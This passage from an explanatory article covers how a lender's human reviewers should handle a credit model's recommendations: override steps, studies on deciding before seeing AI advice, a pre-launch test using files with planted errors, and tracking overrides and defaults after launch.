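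4. **Compare them with soft information.** For each fact you know about the applicant, check whether the score already counts it.
5. **Decide.** Override only if you have information that the score lacks and it is strong enough to move the applicant across the cutoff.
6. **Give a reason.** Write it yourself, attach the evidence, and do not reuse the system's reasons unless they were yours.
7. **Escalate.** Send the file to a senior underwriter if you want to override and a limitation note applies, or if you can't resolve a conflict in the data.

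Step 5 is the hardest, but converting the probabilities to odds helps. The applicant's 21% probability of default is odds of 0.27 to 1, and the 10% cutoff is odds of 0.11 to 1, so new evidence would have to divide the odds by about 2.4 to bring the applicant down to the cutoff. A clean rent record would do that if it were 2.4 times as common among similar borrowers who repay as among those who default. If 90% of those who repay and 60% of those who default have clean records, the ratio is only 1.5, and the estimate falls to about 15%. The lender could calculate the required ratio for each file and print it beside the cutoff.

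The finished record for this applicant might look like this.

| Entry | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Data correction | Limit on card B: $2,200 (statement of 20 February). Utilisation changed from 78% to 75%. |
| First view, 10:42 | Approve. Steady rent payments and enough income. |
| Score opened, 10:43 | 21%, refuse. Model 4.2, explanation 1.3. |
| Information not in the score | 30 months of rent on time (ledger attached). |
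| Reviewer's proposal, 10:51 | Approve against the recommendation. |
| Escalation | The short-history note applies. Sent to senior underwriter. |
| Final decision | Refuse. The rent record probably lowers the risk to about 15%, still above the cutoff. |
| Principal reasons | Length of credit history; credit utilisation. |

The times show that the reviewer formed a view before opening the score. The entry on rent matters even though the lender refused the loan. If the same reason appears in hundreds of records, the lender should consider adding rent to the model.

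### Does deciding first help?

Step 2 is a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), the best-known test of this design, found a clear benefit and a drawback. In the study, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and tried to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click to see the advice.

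When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its advice picked the wrong ingredient it suggested 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people given one of the three prompts. The share who picked the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27% with the prompts, but people with no AI got 49% of the same questions right. The three prompts did not differ significantly from one another.

Accuracy across all questions was 56% without a prompt and 57% with one. For the averages to be that close, accuracy must have fallen when the AI was right, from about 72% to 67% by a rough calculation. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) makes the same criticism, that forcing functions also reduce reliance on correct predictions.

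An experiment with professionals points the same way. *Who Goes First?* (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays, either with the AI's findings on the screen from the start or after making a provisional diagnosis. On findings where experts usually agree, the results were:

| | AI shown at once | Diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

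With so few radiologists, these differences could easily be due to chance. If they are real, deciding first raises accuracy by four points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by two when the AI is right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. At a lender whose model was wrong on 10% of files, deciding first would lower accuracy by 1.4 points.

People who commit to an answer also tend to keep it. The radiologists revised only 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reluctance in ten datasets, none about credit. When advice contradicted an answer people had already given, they switched only 34% of the time if the advice was correct, though they rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong.

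Berger and colleagues propose sending disagreements to a second person, who decides without seeing the AI's advice. In 1,000 typical cases from their data, about 340 were disagreements. People who received the AI's advice were right on roughly 175 of these, while a second person would have been right on about 210. Over all cases, the second person would have raised accuracy by 4.45 percentage points, but between 22% and 49% of cases would have needed a second review. Berger and colleagues calculated these results by recombining recorded judgements, and nobody has yet tried the procedure on these tasks in practice. The procedure did worse than AI advice with an explanation in three comparisons on a task where people alone were right 51% of the time.

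A lender might benefit from the procedure if its reviewers are accurate enough. If reviewers are right with probability h, the model is right with probability m, and their errors are independent, the procedure is right with probability hm + h²(1 − m) + h(1 − h)m. With a model that is 85% accurate, the procedure would be 91% accurate if reviewers were 80% accurate. If reviewers were 70% accurate, it would be 84.7% accurate, no better than the model alone. In lending, people and models often miss the same bad loans, so the real figures would probably be lower.

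Other experiments give reasons for caution about prompts in general. *AI Watchdog* cites one with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* cites work in which such prompts may have increased overreliance. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), a fact-checking experiment, breaking the decision into several steps reduced overreliance somewhat but made people less confident and less willing to use the AI's final advice.

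The added time depends on the prompt and the workload. A 30-second wait adds half an hour to a day of 60 files. A first view that takes a minute adds an hour, unless the reviewer saves some of that time later. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) cites the radiologists' experiment as one where the extra step did not change the time spent.

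Their own experiment, with 316 people solving logic puzzles, shows why a busy lender might still want the step. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first were quicker than the other groups but followed more wrong advice. This pattern did not appear without time pressure. Forming a view first does not remove the influence of the advice, though. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who had already made their own estimate moved about halfway towards the AI's on average, and they gave the AI more weight when short of time.

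Slower review is not always better. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake took longer but also tended to follow wrong advice more often. A lender that measured only minutes per file could mistake hesitation for careful review.

On this evidence, it is hard to justify requiring a first view on every file before the lender has tested the requirement. The lender still needs some first views to measure reliance, so a reasonable compromise is to require them throughout the test, then on a random fifth of files, and on more files only if the test shows a benefit.

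### A test before launch

Belton and colleagues note that UK financial firms must, where appropriate, test whether their communications help customers make decisions. A lender should test its reviewers' screen at least as thoroughly, using its own reviewers and copies of old files with planted errors.

| Planted error | Example | Matching file without the error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | A missing card limit raises utilisation from 35% to 70% | Utilisation really is 70% |
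| Someone else's record | Another person's missed payments appear in the file | The missed payments are the applicant's |
| Ignored evidence | A letter shows that the applicant's job ends next month; the model recommends approval | The letter is about a new job title |
| Missing debt | The file omits a $15,000 loan that appears in the bank statements | The payments in the statements are for a loan already on file |
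| Wrong explanation | The screen reverses the sign of one factor, but the recommendation is right | The explanation is correct |

The matching files help identify reviewers who simply object more often. The test should include both mistaken approvals and mistaken refusals. For the first two types, the lender finds the right answer by rerunning the model with the correct data. For the others, two senior underwriters should agree on the right answer before the test begins.

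Reviewers should work with three screens: the data and score without an explanation, the full screen at once, and the full screen after the reviewer has formed a first view. Each reviewer can use all three on different files, in random order because participants in the experiment by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues got faster with practice. The lender should decide in advance on its main measures and its rule for launching, so that it can't pick a flattering result afterwards.

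Two rates matter most. The correction rate is the share of wrong recommendations on which the reviewer makes the right decision. The spoiling rate is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer overturns. Suppose reviewers use each screen for 1,000 reviews, 200 with wrong recommendations and 800 with right ones.

| Screen | Wrong advice corrected | Right advice spoiled | Right decisions | Minutes per file |
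|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80 (40%) | 48 (6%) | 832 | 4 |
| Full screen at once | 90 (45%) | 32 (4%) | 858 | 5 |
| First view, then full screen | 110 (55%) | 64 (8%) | 846 | 7 |

All three setups beat the model alone, which is right on 800 of every 1,000 test files. But the lender planted errors in 20% of those files, and in live work the model may be wrong on only 8%. At the same rates, reviewers would get 897 of 1,000 live files right with no explanation, 919 with the full screen at once and 890 with a first view, while the model alone would get 920. A screen that looked successful in the test could therefore make live decisions slightly worse than using the model alone.

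The lender should then estimate what each kind of error costs. Per 1,000 live files, reviewers correct 8 more errors with the first view than with the full screen at once, but they also wrongly overturn about 37 more correct recommendations. The first view is worthwhile only if correcting an error saves more than 4.6 times what overturning a correct recommendation costs. That is possible if most corrections prevent a $5,000 loss and most wrongly overturned recommendations lose a good loan worth $900. The first view also takes two extra minutes per file, or about 33 hours per 1,000 files.

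The ten-point difference in correction rates is also uncertain, with an approximate 95% range of 0 to 20 points. That range treats every review as independent, but reviews by the same person are not, so the uncertainty is probably larger. The lender should also report results for each type of error, but with about 40 reviews of each type per screen, it could detect only large differences.

Reviewers' first answers, recorded before they see the score, show where errors arise. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when a reviewer's first answer matches the model's advice, so the lender should count those files separately. Suppose that, on the 200 wrong recommendations in the last row, reviewers started with the right answer on 130, kept it on 105 and gave it up on 25 after seeing the score. On the other 70, they started with the same wrong answer as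 the model and corrected only five. The remaining 65 errors have little to do with the explanation, so the lender should improve the data display first.

Reviewers who know that a fifth of the files contain errors will look harder than usual. A second, longer test could mix a few planted files into ordinary work, with safeguards so that no real applicant receives a decision based on one.

### After launch: overrides and repayment

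In the ASU News interview, Lu advised banks to define who has the authority to decide, set rules for overrides, and regularly review their effect on mistaken approvals and refusals. The decision record provides the data for this review. Here are the results for 1,000 files after 24 months.

| Recommendation | Reviewer's decision | Files | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | 560 | 34 (6%) |
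| Approve | Refuse | 40 | Unknown |
| Refuse | Approve | 60 | 9 (15%) |
| Refuse | Refuse | 340 | Unknown |

Reviewers made 100 overrides, but the lender can check outcomes only for the 60 that led to a loan. Nine of those borrowers (15%) defaulted. If the model's average estimate for the 60 was 19%, that implies about 11 defaults, so reviewers may have picked slightly safer borrowers than the scores indicated. But 15% is above the lender's 10% cutoff, so the average loan in this group fell short of its standard. With only 60 loans, the plausible range for the true default rate is roughly 6% to 24%. That range includes both 10% and 19%, so the results don't support either conclusion.

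The lender should group overrides by reason and by reviewer only once there are enough of them. After six months, it can check for payments that are 60 days late as an early warning, but it should wait for the full 24 months before changing the rules.

The lender has no repayment records for the 380 applicants it refused. Some may have borrowed elsewhere and repaid, but at a different interest rate or for a different amount. The lender also can't assume that they would have behaved like the people it approved, because reviewers and the model refused them for reasons that may predict default. These missing records also affect the next model. Tiwari's data, for example, covers only loans that Lending Club accepted, so a model trained on it has no direct information about the people the platform turned away.

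Lending to a small random sample of refused applicants would provide some of the missing repayment data. Suppose that in one year reviewers refuse 400 people whom the model recommended approving. The lender sets aside cases with suspected fraud or unaffordable repayments, then gives small loans to 40 of the rest, chosen at random. If three default, the default rate is 7.5%, below the cutoff, which would suggest that reviewers were turning away many good borrowers. The estimate would be rough and would not cover the cases the lender had set aside.
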